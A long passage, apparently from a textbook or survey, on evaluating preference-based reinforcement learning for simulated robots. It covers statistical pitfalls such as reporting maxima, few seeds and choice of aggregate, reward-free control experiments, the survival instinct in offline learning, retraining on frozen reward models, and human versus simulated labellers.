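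The maximum success rate across repeated tests is biased upwards even if the agent never changes. If a policy succeeds in exactly 60% of attempts and is tested 20 times with ten episodes each, the best of the 20 tests will, by luck, show a success rate of about 87% on average. With 50 episodes per test, luck has less effect, but the best test will still average about 73%.

Reporting maxima also favours unstable methods. If one method stays at 70% throughout late training while another averages 70% but swings between 50% and 90%, the second gets a score of 90%. The problem can be worse with several tasks. If researchers take the maximum separately for each task, the maxima may come from different points in training, and their average then combines results from different policies instead of measuring a single one.

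Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) also warn in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that reporting maxima inflates scores. Experimenters can easily avoid this by deciding before training which score to report, such as the last checkpoint's score or the average over the last five. They can still pick the best checkpoint if they measure its reported score on a fresh set of test episodes.

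### When the labels and the grade come from the same formula

The main objection to these evaluations is that the same reward is used to produce the labels and to grade the agent. A high score therefore shows that the agent recovered the reward, but not that a person would like the result.

One Walker in the PEBBLE paper illustrates the difference. It earned the maximum score on the Control Suite's own reward but walked on only one leg. Lee and colleagues trained another Walker with PEBBLE, answering the queries themselves by comparing one-second clips. After 200 queries, the robot walked on both legs, in a way they describe as more natural and humanlike. None of their experiments with human feedback took more than an hour of a person's time.

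The evidence for this is informal. The authors served as the teachers and also judged the outcome, and the paper illustrates it with five video frames of each agent. It doesn't report how often training on the benchmark's reward leads to a one-legged gait. But one such case is enough to show a problem with normalized return. The baseline is an agent trained on the ground-truth reward, so the one-legged walker would score 1 by definition. The one-legged gait already earns the maximum reward, so the two-legged walker could hardly score higher, and the 200 human answers would produce little or no measured improvement.

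Defenders can reply that the test is meant to evaluate the learning algorithm, not the reward, and that this is only possible where researchers know the right answer. The test is also harder than the word "circular" suggests. An oracle that always picks one of two segments gives at most one bit of information per query, so 1,400 queries give the agent at most 1,400 bits about the reward. SAC trained on the true reward receives a precise number at each of hundreds of thousands of steps. When PEBBLE matches SAC, it does so with far less information about the reward, and the shared formula does not guarantee that result.

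This reply works for the claim that an algorithm can recover a reward like the benchmark's. It is weaker for the claim that one method will learn better from people than another, because that claim also assumes that the ranking of methods stays the same when the target is a person's idea of good walking instead of the suite's formula. A method might do well partly because it assumes something that happens to be true of the benchmark's reward, for example that the value of a moment depends only on the robot's current state. That assumption fails for a person who cares about the rhythm of a gait, so the ranking might change.

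Meta-World's success rate makes the evaluation somewhat less circular. The oracle's answers come from the dense reward, while the success rate comes from a separate check of where the object ended up. A method can therefore recover the reward well and still get a low success rate if the reward favours hovering. If an agent trained on the true reward also has a low success rate, the problem is probably the reward rather than the learning method. However, the same developers wrote the rewards and the success conditions, and they adjusted the V2 rewards until an agent that maximised them usually succeeded. The success rate therefore agrees with the reward more closely than an unrelated test would.

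### Why one run is not enough

Two training runs with identical settings can produce very different results. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several causes, including the network's random starting values, the agent's random exploration and the order in which it replays stored experience. Preference learning adds another, the random choice of segments for the teacher to compare. Researchers therefore repeat training with different seeds, the numbers that initialise the random number generator, and the textbook calls a result from a single seed "an anecdote".

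Agarwal and colleagues note that deep reinforcement learning papers typically use only three to ten runs per task. They criticise the common habit of comparing averages from so few runs without showing how uncertain these averages are. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. For $n$ runs whose scores have a standard deviation of $s$, it is

$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

and a rough 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the average. With few runs the interval should be wider, because the standard deviation is itself only an estimate. Student's t-distribution supplies the right multiplier: 2.3 standard errors for ten runs, 2.8 for five and 4.3 for three.

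Extra test episodes can't make up for a lack of training runs, because policies trained with the same method can differ in their true success rates. For example, a method might succeed 70% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between the true success rates of its trained policies.

| Training runs | Test episodes per run | Standard error of the average, in points |
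|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 500 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 50 | 4.7 |

Running ten times as many test episodes barely reduces the standard error, while doubling the number of runs reduces it by almost a third. Treating the 500 episodes in the first row as independent would give a standard error of about 2 points, which is far too small.

The bootstrap is an alternative to the formula. The program draws ten times at random from the experiment's ten scores, allowing repeats, and averages the results. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of these averages. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap as the default because it makes fewer assumptions about how the scores are distributed, but cautions that it generally needs more data to give narrow intervals.

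Neither interval method helps when all runs have the same score, which is common with success rates. If five runs all reach 100%, both give an interval of zero width, even though a learning algorithm that fails completely in 45% of its runs would produce five perfect runs about one time in 20.

Readers also need to know what an error band shows. The bands in the PEBBLE paper are standard deviations across ten runs, which show how much individual runs vary. B-Pref's main results use 95% confidence intervals, which show the uncertainty of the summary score. With ten runs, a band of one standard deviation on either side of the mean is about 1.4 times as wide as the t-based 95% confidence interval calculated from the same data.

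Making more comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm. An experimenter who compares two equally good methods with B-Pref's six teachers on its four tasks makes 24 comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and they are independent, there is a 71% chance that at least one will show a difference that isn't real. The textbook suggests corrections such as Bonferroni's, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, giving a threshold of about 0.2% for each of the 24.

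### Mean, median and interquartile mean

Researchers also have to decide how to combine the runs into one score. The mean uses every run but is sensitive to a few extreme ones. The median is the middle score, or the average of the middle two, and is unaffected by how good or bad the others are. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM), the average of the middle half of the runs. It is less sensitive to outliers than the mean and uses more of the runs than the median.

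The choice can decide which method wins. Here are invented success rates in per cent for three methods with ten runs each, sorted from worst to best:

| Method | Ten runs | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 10, 20, 70, 80, 90, 90, 100, 100 | 56 | **75** | 62 |
| B | 55, 60, 60, 65, 65, 65, 65, 70, 70, 75 | 65 | 65 | **65** |
| C | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60, 60, 60, 70, 100, 100 | **69** | 60 | 61 |

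A quarter of ten runs is 2.5, so the IQM here drops the two lowest and two highest runs and gives half weight to the next run at each end. For method A, this gives (5 + 20 + 70 + 80 + 90 + 45)/5 = 62. Software that rounds 2.5 down to 2 would average the remaining six runs equally and get 60.

Method A has the best median because six of its runs went well, and the median doesn't depend on how badly the other four failed. C has the best mean because two of its runs were perfect. B has the best IQM, which excludes those two runs. But none of these rankings is secure. The 95% confidence intervals for the means, calculated with Student's t-distribution, are 25 to 87 for A, 61 to 69 for B and 57 to 81 for C. With ten runs each, the experimenter can say that A is much less consistent than B, but not which method is best on average.

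For learning from human feedback, the worst runs arguably deserve more weight than they get in the IQM. An experimenter can easily start another run when one fails in simulation, but if a run fails after a person has answered 1,000 queries, that person's time may be lost. Method A would be a risky choice for such a project because it fails almost completely in three or four runs out of ten. These failures are not apparent from its IQM of 62, which is close to B's 65.

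The IQM can hide even more when it covers several tasks. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022), for example, pools the runs from all tasks before averaging the middle half. With four tasks and ten runs on each, the pool has 40 runs and the IQM drops the ten lowest. If a method fails in every run on one task, all ten of those failures may be dropped. B-Pref avoids this problem by reporting the IQM separately for each task.

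With only ten runs per task, a paper can plot every score. For larger experiments, *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* also uses performance profiles, curves that show how the runs are distributed over the range of scores. Such a curve would make Method A's failures easy to see, because 40% of its runs score 20% or less, while no run of B or C scores below 55%.

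## Checking that the result depends on the feedback

A preference-trained agent could earn 95% of the return of an agent trained on the true reward, over enough runs to rule out luck, without having learned from the teacher's answers. It may instead have learned, for example, from recordings that mostly show good behaviour, a rule that ends the episode when the robot falls, or an exploration phase that already gets the robot moving. To check whether the feedback mattered, the experimenter has to remove the information in it, leave everything else unchanged and run the experiment again.

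### Ways to remove the feedback

| Control | What the experimenter does | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | Gives every step a reward of 0 | The recordings or the learning algorithm produce the behaviour without a reward |
| Constant reward | Gives every step the same positive reward | The same, or the agent benefits from longer episodes |
| Random reward | Gives every recorded step a random number | The agent can ignore a meaningless reward |
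| Negated reward | Reverses the sign of the true reward | Even misleading feedback does little harm |
| Shuffled labels | Collects answers as usual, then reassigns them to queries at random | The content of the answers doesn't matter |
| Exploration only | Sets the feedback budget to zero | The exploration phase produces the behaviour |

Zero and constant rewards have different effects when episodes vary in length. Suppose a task ends when the robot falls, and the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step and discounts each later step by another 1%. Its discounted return is about 39 if it falls after 50 steps and almost 100 if it stays up for 1,000. The agent can therefore learn to stay upright from a reward that contains no information about the task. With zero reward, the return is 0 in both cases.

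Shuffling the labels is the most complete of these tests because it keeps the reward model and its training in place. It may also hurt performance more than giving a random reward at each step. Random rewards tend to average out over repeated visits to similar states, but a reward model trained on shuffled labels gives similar states similar scores, so it can steadily push the agent towards arbitrary behaviour. Most of the published evidence comes from changing the reward directly, which takes less work.

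### Offline agents that do well without a reward

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) tested whether offline learning from the usual recordings needs a reward at all. They used D4RL, a popular collection of datasets that includes simulated robots, mazes, a kitchen and road traffic. Its robots resemble those of the Control Suite, but its hopper and walker2d episodes end when the robot falls. The dataset names describe where the recordings came from. For example, "medium" recordings come from a half-trained agent, and "medium-replay" recordings contain everything an agent did while training to that level.

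They trained agents on the true reward, on zero reward, and on a constant equal to the dataset's average reward. The table gives some of the returns, averaged over three runs, for advantage-weighted regression (AWR), one of their four offline algorithms.

| Recordings | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 4,138 | 3,935 | 3,830 | −286 |
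| halfcheetah-medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| hopper-medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| halfcheetah-random | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 |
| maze2d-umaze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| maze2d-medium | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

On halfcheetah-medium-replay, removing the reward lowered the agent's return by only 7%. AWR imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that led to better results than expected. With zero reward, no action is better than any other, so all weights are equal and AWR becomes behaviour cloning, or plain imitation. This works on halfcheetah because the recorded agent was already competent. In the mazes, the recordings show a ball travelling to random places, so the agent needs a reward to learn where to go.

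Shin and colleagues turned the comparison into a percentage:

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\text{true} - \text{best control}}{\text{true} - \text{worst control}} \times 100\%$$

The controls are the two constant rewards and the random policy. For halfcheetah-medium-replay, the degradation is (4,138 − 3,935)/(4,138 + 286), or 4.6%. A negative degradation counts as 0. The main preference experiments used five datasets with a degradation of about 20% or more.

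Their results also show how high scores can mislead without this check. On a scale where the random policy scores 0 and the true reward 100, their agents trained on preferences scored 99 or 100 on halfcheetah-medium-replay, depending on whether the program picked queries at random or by disagreement between reward models. But the constant reward, converted to the same scale, scored 95, so those scores are little evidence that the feedback mattered. On hopper-medium, the preference-trained agents scored 90 and 94, below the constant reward's 104. The feedback clearly helped on maze2d-umaze, where they scored 78 and 94 and the constant reward scored 13.

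The 20% threshold does not guarantee a useful test. The halfcheetah-random dataset just reaches it, but even with the true reward the agent's return is only 11, which means it hardly runs. For one of the five chosen datasets, a kitchen task, the published score is 0.3 with either the true reward or zero reward, so its selection depends on digits lost in rounding.

### The survival instinct

Agents trained on wrong rewards sometimes do better than the behaviour in the recordings, so imitation can't fully explain their performance. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, attributed this to a combination of cautious algorithms and helpful data.

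Offline algorithms cannot correct their mistakes by trying things out, so many of them assume the worst about actions that the recordings don't contain. One method in the paper subtracts a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times an action occurs in a given state. An action recorded 100 times gets a tenth of the penalty of an action recorded once.

Such an agent plans ahead to stay in familiar territory, which the authors call a survival instinct. They proved that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently cautious algorithm approximately solves the following problem, whatever reward $\tilde r$ the experimenter attaches to the recordings:

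$$\max_\pi \; V_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to } \pi \text{ staying within the recorded states and actions}$$

Here $V_{\tilde r}(\pi)$ is the long-run reward of policy $\pi$. If every policy that meets the constraint does the task well, the choice of reward hardly matters.

A small grid containing lava and a key, which is the goal, illustrates this. Recordings ended early when the agent touched the lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. Behaviour cloning failed on this data because it copied the bad attempts along with the good ones. The cautious agent learned to reach the key even when the rewards were zero, random or negated, because the key was the only place where it could stay without going beyond what the recordings covered.

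The same pattern occurs in hopper and walker2d, where a fall ends the recording. In most of those datasets, longer recordings have higher returns, so staying within the data for a long time largely means hopping or walking without falling. Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. On datasets where recording length and return were closely linked, the two most cautious algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, generally did well with wrong rewards, and in a few cases better than with the true one.

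The effect was weaker when the recordings came from many different policies, as in the medium-replay datasets for hopper and walker2d. An agent can then stay within the data in many ways, and only some of them are good. Halfcheetah episodes all have the same length, so length gives no hint of quality. Agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better in halfcheetah than the recorded behaviour or an imitation of it, although that score can still be high.

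### The same effect on Meta-World

Li and colleagues also ran experiments on the ten Meta-World tasks in MT10 and the five test tasks in ML45. For each task, they recorded ten attempts by Meta-World's hand-written program and 100 attempts by the same program with random noise added to its actions. They trained ten agents per setting and tested each on 50 goals that were not in the recordings.

With wrong rewards, ATAC and PSPI generally succeeded at least as often as behaviour cloning. They did clearly better on some tasks, including inserting a peg, pushing an object and reaching a point. The main exceptions were tasks such as opening a drawer or closing a box, where they did worse than cloning even with the true reward.

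The successes are surprising because random rewards should favour failed attempts. If each step earns a random number between 0 and 1, a failed attempt of 500 steps collects about 250 points, while a success after 100 steps collects about 50. But in the data, success is marked as a final state where the agent can remain, whereas the recording of a failed attempt just stops. A cautious algorithm treats whatever would follow that point as bad, and with enough planning it avoids the path that leads there.

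Other algorithms gave different results. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which many offline preference papers use, gradually got worse as the reward moved further from the true reward, though its performance often stayed close to that of behaviour cloning. The decision transformer, which predicts actions from a desired return, did about equally well with every reward.

Li and colleagues present the survival instinct partly as good news. Someone who can't specify a reward may still get a safe, competent robot by choosing the recordings carefully. For an evaluator of preference learning, the same property is a problem, because it can give a poor reward model a high score. They recommend training every offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one, and propose a measure of how much the data help:

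$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{J^*}{J^* - J_{\text{worst}}}$$

$J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return, and $J_{\text{worst}}$ is the lowest return among the three agents trained on zero, random and negated rewards. If $J^*$ is 100 and $J_{\text{worst}}$ is 90, the bias is 10. If $J_{\text{worst}}$ is 20 instead, the bias is 1.25. The bias is infinite if $J_{\text{worst}}$ equals $J^*$.

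### Recordings on which wrong rewards fail

In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) built new datasets from Meta-World and the Control Suite to avoid this problem. For the main set, they trained SAC agents on the true reward and saved everything the agents did, including their early failures. They aimed to stop at about 50% success, but because they checked only every 50,000 steps, the actual success rates ranged from 32% to 78%. On the Control Suite, they stopped at about half the final return.

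A second Meta-World set mixes expert behaviour on the task with random actions and expert behaviour from other tasks. In both sets, an agent can stick to recorded behaviour without doing the task.

They then trained IQL on the true reward and three wrong ones, with six runs each. The table gives the success rates in per cent on the main Meta-World set. The last two columns show the results with 500 comparisons from a simulated teacher, using either a standard reward model or their own method, LiRE. LiRE builds ranked lists of segments by comparing each new segment with those already in the list until it finds the right place.

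| Task | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated | Standard reward model | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press Topdown | 88.3 | 12.1 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 67.2 |
| Box Close | 93.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10.3 | 51.5 |
| Dial Turn | 75.4 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 2.4 | 50.2 | 79.1 |
| Sweep | 98.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 79.8 | 77.5 |
| Button Press Topdown Wall | 56.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 79.1 |
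| Sweep Into | 78.8 | 24.7 | 23.4 | 0.1 | 24.8 | 49.1 |
| Drawer Open | 100.0 | 25.7 | 22.3 | 0.0 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Lever Pull | 98.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 50.5 | 95.7 |

Wrong rewards fail on these recordings, as intended. On the second Meta-World set, no wrong reward led to more than 5% success, against 65% to 85% with the true reward. The Control Suite returns tell a similar story:

| Task | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated | LiRE, 500 comparisons |
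|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-hop | 158 | 19 | 20 | 0 | 99 |
| walker-walk | 840 | 190 | 234 | 29 | 822 |
| humanoid-walk | 251 | 60 | 65 | 1 | 104 |

On Sweep Into, the standard reward model led to 24.8% success and zero reward led to 24.7%, so the 500 comparisons brought no measurable benefit, even though the model's score was nearly a third of the true reward's 78.8%. Five of the seven preference methods that Choi and colleagues tested with that budget scored between 21% and 26% on this task. As with the score for standing still, an evaluator can subtract the zero-reward score from both the method's score and the true reward's before dividing the first by the second. This lowers LiRE's result on Sweep Into from 62% of the true reward's to 45%.

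Labels can be useful even when the score is no better than the control's. When Choi and colleagues trained the standard reward model for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300, success rose from 24.8% to 36.0% on Sweep Into and from 9.6% to 32.9% on Button Press Topdown. The labels contained useful information that the reward model hadn't learned in 300 passes.

The lead of a new method also needs checking, because LiRE changes two things at once. Besides ranking segments, it replaces the exponentials in the Bradley–Terry formula with the summed rewards themselves:

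$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\hat R(A)}{\hat R(A) + \hat R(B)}$$

with all rewards kept positive. On Sweep Into, the standard reward model reached 49.7% with this formula and no ranking, so the formula explains LiRE's whole lead there. On Button Press Topdown, the formula alone gave 36.9%, ranking alone 12.9% and both together 67.2%.

### How later papers use these controls

Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, chose the Meta-World datasets of Choi and colleagues because training with wrong rewards fails on them. Kang and Oh's method, APPO, had the best average rank of the five methods across the main set. But on Sweep Into it succeeded in 24% of attempts with 500 comparisons and 18% with 1,000, no better than the 25% that Choi and colleagues got with zero reward. The average rank doesn't reveal this, because a method can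 rank well on a task where all methods fail.

Even that comparison is imperfect because the control score comes from IQL. APPO is more closely related to ATAC, which did better than IQL with wrong rewards in Li and colleagues' experiments. A dataset may be safe for testing one algorithm but not another. For example, Shin and colleagues found no loss on hopper-medium-replay when they gave AWR a constant reward, whereas Li and colleagues found that wrong rewards generally hurt performance on that dataset. Anyone who introduces a new offline algorithm should therefore run it with zero reward, even on a dataset that others have checked.

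Yang and colleagues avoided D4RL's locomotion recordings because of the survival instinct. Their Control Suite recordings come from an agent that explored without a reward. In their comparison, five earlier methods scored at most 220 on walker-walk, close to the 190 that Choi and colleagues got with zero reward. Those methods may have learned little or nothing from the labels, but the evidence is weak because the two studies used different recordings.

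When Yang and colleagues cut the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200 on four Quadruped tasks, their method's performance fell by only about 10%. This could mean that the method uses feedback efficiently or that it hardly needs feedback, and only a run with no comparisons can show which. They ran something close to this control on walker-walk and quadruped-walk, where switching off the part of the fine-tuning that uses preferences lowered returns.

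Behaviour cloning is another useful baseline. When Taranovic and colleagues gave each method 50 comparisons on ten Meta-World tasks, cloning succeeded in 46% of attempts on average. Three of the preference methods did slightly worse, at 42% to 46%, and PAWS reached 51% or 52%. With 500 comparisons, PAWS rose to 78% and cloning to 57%. Using more comparisons adds recorded behaviour as well as answers, so part of the improvement in any method may come from the extra recordings.

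Other researchers still use the datasets that Li and colleagues warned about. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses D4RL's medium-expert and medium-replay recordings, alongside Meta-World. *OPRIDE* (2026) includes hopper-medium and walker2d-medium, where length and return are strongly linked. Its published scores on walker2d-medium range from 70.6 to 72.7 across four methods. One would expect such a narrow range if the recordings mattered more than the labels, though the scores on hopper-medium vary more, from 23.0 to 38.5.

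### Controls for online training

An agent that learns online can try any action and has no recorded data to stay close to, so if a reward model overrates some strange behaviour, the agent may well find it. The survival instinct therefore doesn't explain good results in the PEBBLE line of work.

Control Suite episodes all have the same length, so a constant reward also gives every policy the same total. SAC adds a bonus for varied actions, and with no other difference to learn from, it learns to move more randomly. The true return can still be well above zero, for example when a quadruped merely stays upright, so the zero-feedback score has to be measured by running the exploration phase.

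Another control tests how complicated a policy has to be to do well. In the 2018 paper *Simple Random Search Provides a Competitive Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, Horia Mania, Aurelia Guy and Benjamin Recht showed that very simple policies, which multiply the observation by a table of numbers, can solve the standard MuJoCo locomotion tasks. For a halfcheetah with 17 observations and 6 motors, the table has 102 numbers. The program nudges the numbers in a random direction and in the opposite direction, compares the returns and moves them towards the better side. This method used about as little experience as the leading neural network methods of the time, though results varied widely between random seeds.

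Antonin Raffin and colleagues later went further in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, testing a controller that drives each joint with a simple repeating wave and ignores the robot's sensors. Its scores on five locomotion tasks were respectable, though not the best.

Both controllers show that a simple policy can get a high locomotion score, but they were tuned on the true reward, so they don't show that an agent can walk without feedback. If a new preference method needs 1,000 comparisons on such a task, a useful baseline would be a wave controller that the same teacher tunes by comparing its gaits. A method that can't beat this baseline has gained little from its reward model.

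### Training a fresh agent on the finished reward model

A preference-trained agent can also do well even if its final reward model is poor. During interactive training, the reward model only has to favour some improvement on the current behaviour, because later queries can correct its mistakes. The final policy results from all the versions of the reward model used during training, but the last version may no longer rate early behaviour correctly.

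McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, froze the finished reward model, trained a new agent on it from scratch and graded that agent by the true reward. They used a version of HalfCheetah whose true reward depends only on forward speed and motor effort. A simulated teacher answered 2,000 queries in 50 rounds, and the training loop resembled PEBBLE's but had no exploration phase.

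They varied the original agent's total training from one million to eight million steps while keeping the number of queries fixed. This widened the gap between rounds from 20,000 steps, the interval PEBBLE used on the Control Suite, to 160,000. For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new agents on each finished reward model.

With longer training, the original agents earned higher returns, but the new agents earned lower ones. An evaluator who looked only at the original agents would have chosen the setting that produced the worst reward models for retraining.

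McKinney and colleagues suggest that the cause is which behaviour the teacher sees. When the agent trains for a long time between rounds of feedback, most segments show it running well, and few show the transition from stumbling to running. A new agent begins by stumbling, and the reward model has had little training on that behaviour. This explanation fits their data, but they did not test it by adding more segments from early in training.

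McKinney and colleagues also tried a grid with two rooms, where the true reward is for staying in the inner room. The original agents seldom visited the outer room, and single reward models sometimes wrongly gave it high values. Some new agents then went there and earned almost nothing, while others did better than the originals. Averaging five reward models shrank the false high values, and every new agent did at least as well as its original. The averaging barely changed the original agents' scores, so an ordinary evaluation would not have shown its benefit.

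In a simpler grid, longer training did not make retraining fail, so not every task shows the problem. The problem also may not matter to someone who only wants a working robot, since they can keep the trained policy and discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues accept this for a robot that will stay in its training environment, but argue that such a method has learned a policy rather than a reward. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward with a better algorithm or a different network.

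Offline preference learning includes a version of this test by default, because it always trains a policy from scratch on a finished reward model. But a cautious offline algorithm keeps the policy away from unfamiliar states, where the reward model is most likely to be wrong, so a reward model that works offline could still fail when used to train an agent that explores.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a later, more encouraging result in a different setting. Its method starts from an existing, flawed reward and uses preferences to correct it. New agents trained on the corrected rewards performed almost optimally in simulations of traffic control, blood sugar monitoring and a pandemic. In the blood sugar task, however, performance got worse when training ran for many more steps than the researchers had used while correcting the reward.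 They recommend retraining for the same number of steps. That is sensible if the goal is a good policy, but an evaluator looking for flaws in a reward model should also try the longer run.

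## Testing with people in place of the program

The controls in the previous section show whether an agent learned from its teacher's answers. In nearly all of those experiments the teacher was a program, so the results don't show whether people could have taught the same behaviour. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2025) surveyed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had used human teachers other than their own authors. Among the 18 that reported how many participants they had, the median was 19.

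### Contractors and authors as teachers

Christiano and colleagues compared agents trained on 700 human answers with agents trained on 350, 700 or 1,400 answers from the oracle in their robotics tasks. The robots came from OpenAI Gym, not the Control Suite, though some of the bodies are similar. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient, depending on the task. On most of the seven Atari games, agents trained on human answers did as well as those trained on the oracle's or slightly worse, and 5,500 human answers often worked about as well as 3,300 from the oracle.

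In a few cases people taught better than the oracle. On Ant, a four-legged robot, people were instructed to prefer a robot that stood upright, which helped the agent learn. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car. Human teachers gave credit for any progress towards passing one, and their agent did better than the one trained on the real score. But in Q\*bert, the agent with human teachers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow.

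None of these differences is reliable, because each human result comes from a single run, while the oracle results are averages of three or five runs. On Hopper, progress was irregular because one contractor did not follow the labelling schedule. On two of the robotics tasks, an author provided the labels.

The instructions also limit what the comparison can show. For Walker, the instructions were to look first at whether the robot's centre moved to the right, and to use its height as a tiebreaker. This nearly restates the reward formula in words. Christiano and colleagues had also removed the reward's penalty for motor effort, because a viewer can't see effort. The experiment therefore mainly measured how accurately people apply a rule that matches the reward, rather than what they would want from a walking robot.

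Human feedback is most useful for tasks that no formula can score, but the early evidence on such tasks is mostly demonstrations. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) reports teaching Hopper to do backflips with 900 answers in under an hour. For PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues taught a backflip with 50 answers, taught a cart to swing a pole with another 50, and taught Quadruped to wave a front leg with 200. They could also choose which leg it waved, or which way a robot turned, so the behaviour depended on the answers. Neither benchmark has a score for backflips or waving, so readers can judge the results only from videos. Nobody ran the two methods under the same conditions, so the drop from 900 answers to 50 is not a measured improvement. In both cases the teachers had also designed the method, so they knew what kind of answer would help it.

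### A crowd trains the Walker

The largest comparison on the Control Suite avoids several of these problems. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained Walker to stand, walk and run with a method based on PEBBLE. They collected feedback in ten rounds, 20,000 training steps apart. The last round was at step 190,000, and training continued to step 500,000 without new feedback.

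In each round, 50 people compared each of 200 pairs of clips. They could prefer either clip, call a tie or answer "cannot tell", and the majority decided the label. The researchers dropped the pairs for which most people answered "cannot tell", at most 27 in any round, and trained each agent on 100 of the rest. In total, 2,033 people from 46 countries gave about 280,000 answers. For comparison, the researchers trained a second set of agents on pairs labelled by an oracle teacher, and a third set with SAC on the true reward.

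The table gives normalized returns, averaged over ten runs. Each is the ratio of an agent's return to the SAC agent's return at the same point in training, averaged over the period shown. The first row comes from a separate test in which people and the oracle labelled the same pairs after the exploration phase, and the agents then trained for 20,000 steps.

| Period | Stand: people | Stand: oracle | Walk: people | Walk: oracle | Run: people | Run: oracle |
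|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one round of feedback | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| Steps 0–190,000 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Steps 190,000–500,000 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that human labels are better at the start of training and synthetic labels at the end. The evidence for the early advantage comes from the single-round test. Averaged over the first 190,000 steps, people and the oracle scored almost the same on all three tasks. The score of 1.01 on the running task also means little, because even the SAC agent has probably not learned to run after so few steps.

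Ties may explain the early advantage where it appears. In the first round, people called many ties and the oracle called none. This fits B-Pref's finding that a simulated teacher that could call ties outperformed the oracle on Quadruped. Running that simulated teacher on the same 200 pairs would show whether ties alone produce the advantage or people also noticed something useful.

Ties also lower the measured agreement between people and the oracle. In the first round, the crowd's label matched the oracle's on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. An oracle that always picks a clip can never match a tie, so the remaining 25% to 42% include pairs on which people saw no difference. The authors point out that running had the lowest match but the smallest gap in return, and infer that two teachers can produce similar agents without agreeing closely. That may be true,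 but early returns are least informative for running.

A human label in this experiment is also much better than what one person would give. Individual answers in the first round were barely more consistent than chance. The researchers measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which compares the observed agreement between people with the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}}$$

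In the first round, kappa was about 0.1. If chance alone would make two people agree 40% of the time, this means that they agreed 46% of the time, while a kappa of 0.45 would mean 67%. The majority of 50 such votes can still be a good label, but most experimenters can collect only one vote per pair, and their results might be considerably worse.

### Why the human-trained agents fell behind

After the last round of feedback, the agents with human teachers fell behind on every task, and on standing they hardly improved. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people struggle to guide an agent once its behaviour is close to the target. This is doubtful because agreement, measured by kappa, rose to 0.45 by the final round, and they suggest that it rose because the comparisons had become easier.

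Another possibility is that people agreed with one another on something other than the suite's reward. Standing is the clearest case. Late in training, people agreed with each other more on standing than on walking or running, yet over all of training their labels matched the oracle's least on standing. Standing also had the largest gap in return, 0.61 against 0.96. The researchers graded every agent by the reward that had produced the oracle's labels, so any difference between that reward and the crowd's idea of standing counted against the crowd.

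The size of the gap doesn't rule this out. Walker-stand uses only the posture part of the walking reward, which requires a torso height of 1.2 metres for full marks. A walker with an upright torso about 34 centimetres too low would earn 0.61 per step. Most people would probably accept a walker with bent knees as standing. But the agents may have stood badly by anyone's standard, and the published returns don't show which happened.

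The walking task has a similar complication. In Metcalf and colleagues' example, the "walk" learned from human feedback is actually a run, because both feet leave the ground at once. The people giving feedback may not have made a mistake, since the researchers had reused the 2017 instructions for Walker, whose criteria are movement to the right and then height, with nothing about keeping a foot on the ground. The suite's reward doesn't penalise running either, so the gait itself can't explain why this agent earned less than the oracle's agent, and neither score in the table measures walking in the ordinary sense.

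The timing suggests another explanation. The gap opened when feedback stopped, and the agents then trained for another 310,000 steps on a fixed reward model. That gave them plenty of time to find behaviour that the model scored too highly, and a model trained on human labels may have had more such errors. If so, a few more rounds of human feedback could have closed the gap.

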